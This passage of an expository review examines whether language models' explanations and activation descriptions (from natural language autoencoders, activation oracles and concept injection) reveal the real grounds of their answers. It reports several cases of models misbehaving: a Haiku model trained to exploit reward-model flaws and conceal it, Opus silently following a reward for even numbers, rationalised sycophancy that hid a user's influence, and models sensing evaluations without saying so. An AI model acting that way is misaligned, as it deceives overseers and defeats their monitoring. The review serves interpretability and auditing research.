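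A further reply is that the translation has to work on new cases, but testing it on new sentences of the same kind is not enough. The proof shows only that a perfect translation exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the translation from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. Wu and colleagues also insist on testing with examples that the search never used. But when Sutter and colleagues did this, the untrained models still passed. A better test would use sentences of a different kind and repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained one, the score doesn't support any claim about what the network learned.

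### Three kinds of evidence and their controls

The untrained copy is an example of a matched control. In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh published the most detailed use of such controls on self-explanations, testing whether a model draws on the real cause of its answer when it explains the answer afterwards. Counting how often explanations mention the cause can't show whether the model drew on it.

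Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points:

| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's option | Explanations that credit the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

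The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

In the experiments on activations, the model had to explain the expert's option whether or not it had chosen it. Eftekharizadeh then looked for three kinds of evidence that information about the cue reached the explanation, and gave each its own control:

| Evidence | Matched control | Result |
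|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Random components of the same kind in the same layers | The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, below the required 2.0 |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explaining run | Activations from a run in which the expert chose a different wrong option | The copied activations had an effect of 0.194, and the control had an effect of 0.189 |
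| A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert chose, and editing it changes the explaining run | A direction found in the same way after scrambling the options' labels | In the model with the strongest effect, the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it |

The copied activations show most clearly why the control matters. An effect of 0.194 looks like evidence that the model carried the expert's opinion from its answer into its explanation. But activations carrying a different opinion had almost the same effect, so nearly all of it came from inserting foreign activations at all. The part that depends on the expert's choice is

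specific effect = effect of the tested change − effect of the matched control

or 0.194 − 0.189 = 0.005. In a version that also kept the prompts the same length, the difference was −0.0017, with a range of uncertainty from −0.041 to 0.022. Activations from a run whose cue named an option that didn't exist had ten times the effect of the real ones.

The direction in the activations predicted the expert's choice very well, accounting for 94% to 97% of the variation it was meant to predict in new questions. Yet erasing it had no measurable effect on the explaining run in Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. The largest effect in the study, in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the expert's choice.

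That small effect was reliably larger than the effect of a random direction with the same typical shape as the model's activations. A researcher who had used only this weaker control would have reported a success. The scrambled direction revealed the problem because it came from the same fitting procedure but contained no information about which option the expert had chosen. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, though, so it wasn't a perfectly matched control.

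A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed. Replacing the direction's value with its value from a run with a different expert opinion had an effect of 0.00047, reliably larger than that of either control. But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, so the larger effect may have come from the larger edit. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained, so the model may have responded to the disagreement instead. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass because it met the rules fixed in advance, but warns that it isn't clean evidence of a causal link.

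Fixing the rules in advance mattered for this model. Erasing the direction seemed to have an effect of 0.0018 on an earlier set of questions, but the estimate in the final test was −0.0006, and the true effect could have been zero.

None of this shows that the explanations were rationalisations. Eftekharizadeh changed one direction at a time, at one position in the text, in the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read. The models may have used the information in another layer or form. But the study does show that three common kinds of internal evidence can look convincing without establishing that an explanation drew on the real cause.

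An auditor can use the same approach on a lending model that cites an applicant's postcode. She could copy activations from an application with a different postcode into the run that produces the explanation, then repeat this with another application that has the original applicant's postcode. Only the difference between the two effects would be evidence about the postcode, and only if the two edits were about the same size.

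### Stating the claim and its assumptions

Many mistakes of this kind come from reading one sort of evidence as another. Joshi and colleagues propose sorting claims by a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

- **Association** concerns what goes with what, such as whether activations in some layer predict that a chatbot will refuse a harmful request.
- **Intervention** concerns what happens when someone changes something, such as whether replacing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses.
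- **Counterfactuals** concern what would have happened in a particular case. If the chatbot complied with one harmful request, we can ask which change to its activations would have made it refuse that request.

Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. A claim about the grounds of a single decision is on the top rung, so a probe or an average over many patches is never enough to establish it.

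The hierarchy also helps separate sufficient causes from necessary ones. If patching some neurons reverses a refusal, changing them is enough to change the result, but the original refusal may not have depended on them, since another part of the model might have produced it anyway. Joshi and colleagues recommend both inserting the supposed cause where it was absent and removing it where it was present. They add that a claim of necessity has to state what the experimenter holds fixed, as in the case of the second gunman, who would have fired if the first had not.

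In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Typically, researchers use patching to find a circuit that affects some behaviour and then call it "the" circuit. The estimate depends on how the annotators understood verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

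Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want every paper to state whether its claim is causal, how the evidence is supposed to single out the cause, and which assumptions this requires. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. Economists already follow a similar practice when they claim that a policy caused some effect.

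Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components include every route by which the cause acts, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. The patching illusion violates the second. A researcher who had written that assumption down would have known to check it.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how common the omission is. They also had two people code 30 papers, and again found no such section. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would hardly appear. The proposal is sensible even without these figures. Writing down an assumption doesn't make it true, but it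 lets other researchers see what to challenge.

### Why it is harder to show that something played no part

One clean intervention can show that an applicant's income played a part in a decision, but a researcher has to rule out every route by which her postcode could have acted to show that it played no part. This is a problem for regulators, who often most want to know that a protected characteristic or a proxy for it had no influence.

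A negative result can have many causes. The researcher may have edited the wrong layer, or the model may hold the postcode in a form her method can't read. She may have needed to change several positions at once to produce an effect. A backup component may have taken over when she removed the one she was testing. Makelov and colleagues cite research in which normally inactive components did this in large language models.

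The output may also be too coarse to show the effect. In one set of tests on Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found exactly zero effect on the written explanation in 1,987 of 2,010 measurements. The model always wrote its most probable next token, so a small change in the probabilities usually left the text identical. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes from a failed test only that the claim is "not established".

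Sometimes a system's design shows that a piece of information played no part in a decision. If a program refuses an application before reading the applicant's address, the address on the form can't have affected the refusal. A language model usually reads the whole application, so its designers can't give the same assurance unless they remove the address first. Even then, other details, such as a local employer's name, may reveal roughly where the applicant lives.

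Otherwise, a researcher can put an upper limit on the size of the effect. The comparison of copied activations makes a large specific effect unlikely for the components that Eftekharizadeh tested, but a small one is still possible. To make this limit credible, the researcher should show that the method can detect an effect of the relevant size when one is present. In earlier work with a different cue, Eftekharizadeh's method for finding important components detected a strong effect on a model's answer, with 24 of 476 components accounting for 91% of it. This shows that the method can detect large effects, but not that it would detect one as small as those in the explanations.

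A bank could plant a known effect in a copy of its lending model, for instance by making the postcode shift the score by 0.1, and check whether its tests find it. If they do, and find nothing in the original model, the bank can say that the postcode probably didn't shift the score by as much as 0.1 through any route like the planted one. An auditor could refute that claim by finding such an effect.

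## Can internal states be translated into words that can be checked?

Researchers can train a language model to describe another model's activations in words, and they can check some of its claims. They can easily compare claims about the input with the input itself. Claims about what the model was doing with the input could reveal the grounds of a decision, but researchers need experiments to check them, because a fluent description can be wrong about what the model was doing.

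### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model, usually a copy of the model under study, that takes a question and some of the studied model's activations as input. The question includes placeholder tokens, and a program adds one activation at each of them. A researcher can then ask "What is the secret word?" and read the answer.

According to Anthropic's alignment blog, the researchers trained the oracles only on questions with known answers. Some ask how a model tends to behave under certain instructions, such as to act like a pirate. Others ask for a yes or no about a text, such as whether it is positive. A third kind asks the oracle to predict the words just before or after the point the activation came from. The researchers then tested the oracles on models that withheld information, such as one that gave hints about a word it had learned never to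 state. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, although their training included no activations from those models.

Anthropic also warns that oracles may be too capable. Suppose a model represents several facts about a user, but not that he is Irish. An oracle could infer that from the other facts and wrongly attribute the inference to the model. Similarly, an oracle reading a lending model could infer from the income and repayments that an applicant can't afford the loan, even if the lending model never made that inference.

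The question can also steer the oracle toward a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that simply rewording the questions could raise or lower the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had given a particular answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

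A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation without needing a question about it. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the target model. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor then predicts the original activation from those passages alone, so it can be accurate only if they contain enough information about the activation.

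Training minimises the average squared error

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. It works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text that break off at random points and writes down what a model might be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. Without this preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
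2. The verbalizer describes a batch of new activations.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, and a program measures the error.
4. The program adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error. It also makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small errors, with a penalty for drifting too far from the style it learned in step 1.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat many times. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

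FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. After the preparation in step 1, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presented the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The training has a narrower goal, which is to produce descriptions from which a reconstructor can closely reproduce the original activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. For example, a description might read "a loan application with an income of 25,000, and the model doubts she can repay". If the reconstructor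 needs only the first half, the second half can be false without increasing the error. Even if the second half does reduce the error, a false claim in similar words might do the same, because the reduction comes from how the wording changes the reconstruction.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether errors in a description of an activation can be detected by reconstructing the activation from it, using a publicly released autoencoder. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the description of an activation with descriptions from eight other conversations. The activation's own description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then compared original descriptions with versions in which a single claim had been made false. In a sample of 35, the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time,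 which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance, given a standard error of 6.7 points. This second test assumed that the original descriptions were true. If some weren't, the edit may have replaced one false claim with another, which would pull the result towards 50%.

A larger test points the same way. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of a small Qwen model's activations with an alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction of the activations noticeably worse, though the true share is probably higher because the method isn't very sensitive. Still, paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, while hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so its accuracy seems to depend on the general subject far more than on particular facts.

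A verbalizer could also score well by quoting the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor whose input was the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read the activations at 12 neighbouring positions. These figures are for Qwen3-8B and can't be compared directly with the ones for Claude, but they show that the input text alone can produce much of a respectable score, without any account of what the model was doing.

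### Private codes and invented details

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code in which, say, "blue" stands for a low income. A human reader would misunderstand a description that still worked for the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes should destroy information hidden in the phrasing, but they reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with training. Denamganaï also found that a rewrite by an unrelated model did little damage.

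Codes did appear in Dingeto's experiments on small models with artificial data, where the exact truth was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor exposed the problem. With it, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence. Auditors could run the same check on any autoencoder they rely on.

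Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions with sparse features. They generally agreed, but the descriptions were often much more specific. For example, an active feature for personal finance would be consistent with the claim that a model thinks an income is too low, but would hardly confirm it.

The more obvious problem is that descriptions can contain invented claims. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a second model check each claim about the text against the original. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't contain. Claims that recurred across the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore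 read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur. Recurrence is limited evidence, however, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbalizer describes them all, so errors can recur too.

Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, although the pattern was noisy. Further training should therefore have reduced the number of false claims, but their rate stayed roughly constant. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the training rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth. Other autoencoders may do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details became more common during standard training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

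Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training. The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, and it was told to ignore claims about the model's inner state. The extra training therefore targets mistakes that a careful reader could catch. None of these studies measured how often a verbalizer is wrong about what the model was doing.

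### Editing the description

An intervention can test a description more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the results, and added it to the original activation:

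*h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus. The same replacement consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse". The autoencoder used for Haiku was trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Haiku result is better evidence that the state at that point carried the plan, because adding a "mouse" direction in Opus may simply have made words about mice more likely.

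The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem, because the edit doesn't mention the answer. A user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula and added the resulting difference to the activation there. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

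Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the edit acts much like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The model would respond the same way whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The result is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public service.

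A random vector is also a weak control, as the experiments on self-explanations showed. A better control would be another edit of about the same size, such as changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description of something unrelated to the numbers. If that edit also produced more odd answers, the effect would have little to do with the model's expected reward.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own, so a correct description may not come from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods older than natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without training it for the task, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. A typical test question asks for the currency of a country that the target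 model has just read about. Li and colleagues compared both methods with an ordinary copy of the model that saw the text but no activations:

| Method | Correct, Llama | Correct, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model, with the text only | 64% | 68% |

A verbalizer can therefore pass this test without learning anything about the target model beyond its input text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text often worked about as well as verbalizing the activations, so a verbalizer might also be recovering the text and answering from it.

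Li and colleagues then trained target models on facts about invented people. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted the people's names, but 3% of the time after they shuffled the facts so that a name no longer hinted at a country. The verbalizer seems to have been guessing from the names, because its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

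Both methods scored zero on wholly made-up countries and foods, but this may be because the facts were barely present in the activations. In a related test, a simple probe recovered such facts only 18% to 38% of the time, with at most ten possible answers to choose from. The reverse experiment, in which the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts and the target hadn't, is more worrying. LIT still gave answers that matched those facts 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but none could have come from the target's knowledge.

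The same doubt affects one of the most impressive results for natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with an autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools hadn't done reliably. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights also contained information about the hidden behavior. An auditor looking for a hidden aim may not care whether the clue came from the activation or the verbalizer, but the difference matters a great deal to someone asking whether that aim influenced a particular answer.

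Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence on the other side. They used 32 wordings to ask Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every wording, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions contained information that Qwen didn't use when asked directly. But it was still information about the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much of it by reading.

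### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Verbalizers would be most useful where a model's written reasoning leaves out what moved it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports three tests in which repeating nearby text couldn't help, and the oracles were at or near chance in all of them:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the model wrote any of it. It produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
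- **Rationalised sycophancy.** A model had switched to the answer a user preferred and then argued for it without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that the user hadn't influenced.
- **Missing information.** A logic puzzle lacked a key fact, and the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the model.

The sycophancy test matters most here because the user's preference was one of the grounds for the answer, and the written reasoning concealed it. The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but when the researchers edited the earlier steps, they found that the correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. Still, oracles could detect a slight artificial change to a model's activations before it showed in the text, so they do use information beyond the words themselves. These were early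 oracles, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant improvements from training on the target model's own writing and on questions that can't be answered from nearby text.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on natural language autoencoders. They collected 438 wrong answers that Qwen3-8B gave because of a misleading hint and 438 that it would have given without it, matched for difficulty. A judge tried to distinguish the two groups using descriptions of the activation at the hint. Its performance improved early in the verbalizer's training but levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

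That would help to explain why tools for reading activations didn't help the agents that Karvonen and colleagues asked to predict the effects of editing a prompt. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. A lender's auditor might find "low income" and "refusal" in the same description and still have to guess whether the income led to the refusal.

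Bazzani and Mossing also tested reasoning within a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to next token. Qwen had to answer mathematics problems immediately, so it had to do any working internally. The verbalizer produced five descriptions of the activation just before the answer, and a judge checked whether any of them named a plausible technique. Scores rose early in training and then fell, even while reconstruction kept improving. But a plausible technique may not be the one Qwen used. A verbalizer that recognised a problem about the roots of an equation could name a standard formula for it, even if Qwen had guessed.

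Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success checking whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share of flagged conversations changed as expected when they made the prompts more realistic or pushed the activations towards or away from awareness of a test. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that registered only how artificial a prompt looked would behave the same way. The evidence supports the claim that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

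### When a description counts as evidence

Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation in a lending model as "income too low for these repayments, refusal likely". Before an auditor treats this as evidence of the grounds for a refusal, it should pass five checks:

1. **The claim could be wrong.** "Assessing the applicant's finances" would fit every application and so explains none of them.
2. **The activation contributed something.** The auditor gives the verbalizer, or a similar model, the application without the activation. If it writes the same thing, the description may be a guess from the form. The claim could still be true, but the description adds no evidence for it.
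3. **The description follows the model's state and not the nearby words.** The auditor changes the repayments near the top of the form and reads the activation at an identical phrase further down. The description should change in the right way, and not merely by repeating a keyword.
4. **The words have their ordinary meaning.** A paraphrase should work as well as the original, including with a separately trained reconstructor. Changing "too low" to "high enough" should make the reconstruction worse.
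5. **Changing the state changes the decision as the claim predicts.** The auditor replaces the activation with one from an otherwise identical application with affordable repayments. The score should rise, and by more than it does after a matched control, such as a swap from an application that differs only in an irrelevant detail.

Only the last check tests whether the state was a ground of the decision. The others help the auditor rule out descriptions that are guesses, quotations or codes before she runs that experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works less well where people most need it, because nobody has an independent record of a real model's hidden aims. The auditor can at least say what should happen if the lending claim is true, but to test "the model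 is hiding its real aim", she would first have to work out what the model would do differently if it weren't.

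## Can a model learn to report its own grounds?

Further training can teach a model to report some of the grounds of its answers. In several tests, a model reported these grounds better than a different model trained on the same examples. But most of these tests used short cues that experimenters planted in a question. There is also evidence that models do much of their processing in a form they can't readily put into words, so they may be unable to report some grounds at all.

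### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model has privileged access if it can report something about itself that an outside observer who sees only its inputs and outputs can't. Suppose a lending model explains 100 of its refusals, and experiments confirm the stated ground in 80 of them. A second model, given the same applications and decisions, might also identify the ground correctly in 80. The lending model's reports would then be accurate, but they would not be evidence that it had used any access to its own workings. If the second model got only 60 right, such access might explain the difference.

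The usual test trains two models on the same examples of one model's behaviour and compares them:

advantage = accuracy of model A about A − accuracy of model B about A

Researchers should also swap the roles, since A may simply be better at explaining things.

Binder and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models can learn to predict features of their own outputs by introspection. Sceptics such as Song and colleagues questioned whether this requires any special access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative explanation that a capable model is just good at learning patterns visible from outside.

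A model's own activations can predict whether it will answer correctly better than another model's activations can, but the choice of test questions can hide this advantage. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to make this prediction. Probes on a different model's activations did about as well, apparently because the models tended to get the same questions right. They then kept only the questions on which the models disagreed. On these, a model's own activations gave consistently better predictions for factual questions but not for mathematics. That would make sense if each model remembers different facts. But the result doesn't show that a model can put this information about its own correctness into words.

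### Noticing an injected concept

If researchers put a known concept into a model's activations, they can check its report against something they control. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models:

1. Record the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for other words. The difference stands for the concept of dust.
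2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the "dust" difference to the activations while the model reads the question and replies.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, claims to detect a thought before naming it, and names the right concept.

The order in step 4 matters because a model that has already written "dust" could work out from its own text that something is pushing it towards the word.

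Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests a true rate below about 3%. A report of an injected thought from Opus is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial is very weak evidence against one, because Opus misses most injections. In one failure, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

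Lindsey also injected the concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The model didn't say yes more often, so the injections weren't simply making it agreeable. But the result depends heavily on the prompt. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the share of yes answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

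Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in *Latent Introspection*. By default the model denied that a concept had been injected, even though its middle layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A model's denial may therefore reflect how it has learned to describe itself.

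So far the model has only reported a concept it hadn't used for anything, so its reports don't concern the grounds of a decision. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing that. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as though Opus had written it, then asked whether Opus had meant to. Opus called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that point, Opus tended to accept the word as intentional. It seems to have consulted its earlier state, as an introspective report should, but its report was still false because Lindsey had chosen the word. Like the man who praised the earrings in a photograph he had rejected, Opus claimed a choice it hadn't made, but an internal state supported its claim.

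Lindsey warns that injection puts models in an unnatural situation, and that they may invent the details they add, such as how a thought "feels".

### What a model is ready to say

A model can report a ground only if information about that ground reaches the computation that produces the report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for information that can reach this computation. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

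Let *h*(ℓ, *t*) be the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text, and *h*(final, *t*′) the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the first would alter the second, and average the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

This is a table of numbers (a Jacobian matrix) that converts an activation at layer ℓ into its typical effect on the last layer. The model already has a table, *W*, that converts last-layer activations into a score for every token. The lens combines the two:

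lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The tokens with the largest shares are the lens's reading of the activation.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, both equal to 1. A small increase in the first number raises the score for "income" by three times the increase in one text and by the same amount as the increase in another, so the average effect is 2. A small increase in the second raises the score for "Tuesday" by four times the increase in one text and lowers it by four times the increase in the other, so the average effect is 0. If we ignore the rescaling, the activation gets 2 points for "income" and none for "Tuesday".

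Each token has its own direction in the activations, and only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of combinations that a few of these directions can form. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

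The J-space strongly influenced what the model reported. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet said "Soccer", which the lens had already shown. After the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, it said "Rugby". They then split ordinary representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. They swapped each part separately, scaling both changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

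The model also used the J-space part to reason. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires an intermediate step, "spider", that the model doesn't write out. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space part changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions with a hidden step, swapping the J-space part of that step produced the predicted answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the step did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part fixed.

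Removing the ten strongest directions at each position barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements. The heaviest version of this removal cut accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, which fits the idea that a chain of thought serves some of the same function.

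### Grounds outside the reportable part

Some information affects what a model does without passing through the J-space. When Sonnet continues a text whose lines all have about the same width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. The lens showed no numbers while it kept count, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When Sonnet was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered 46. The same replacement changed its answer to 65.

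The length of the line is plainly one of the grounds for the break. Sonnet can state the length when asked, but to do so it relies on a version of the count that it doesn't need for breaking the line. An experiment with a Spanish passage separated Sonnet's reports from its behavior even more clearly. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Sonnet said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

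A model might therefore report a ground correctly by working it out afresh, without reading the state that produced its decision. If it doesn't work the ground out again, its account might omit it. Suppose training has made a lending model refuse southern applicants so routinely that their postcodes never enter the J-space. The model could then sincerely report everything available to it and still leave out the postcode. Rewarding it for candour wouldn't be enough to fix this.

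That is a possibility, and these experiments don't prove that any ground is permanently unreportable. Gurnee and colleagues list several limits to their method:

- The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some concepts may not appear at all.
- It gives a list of concepts without the relations between them.
- It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, perhaps because it can't read them.
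- Nobody can yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, or explain how information gets into it.

Anthropic published invited replies from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, point out that the J-space may only approximate the set of representations a model can access, because it may miss concepts such as "sheepdog" that have no token of their own. A model may therefore still be able to report a ground outside the J-space by using several words. They accept that some representations have this special role, but are less certain that these form a single connected system.

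The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the J-space with human introspection, which they describe as real but largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking. They suggest that the split between reportable and automatic processing may also explain cases like Haiku's addition, where the model described carrying a 1 it never carried, though they say nobody has documented this well enough yet. A direct test would check whether Haiku's estimate of the sum's size, which it used but didn't mention, lies outside its J-space.

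Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory. His group reproduced several findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, including a weak effect of swaps on what the model reported. Its experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which may be because the model was weaker or because the group made mistakes in the replication. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses but to miss important things.

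### Training on the results of experiments

Untrained models are poor at explaining their own responses to cues, but experiments can supply correct answers for them to learn from. Li, Guo and colleagues used this method:

1. Run a cue experiment on the target model, with a hint such as "Hint: B".
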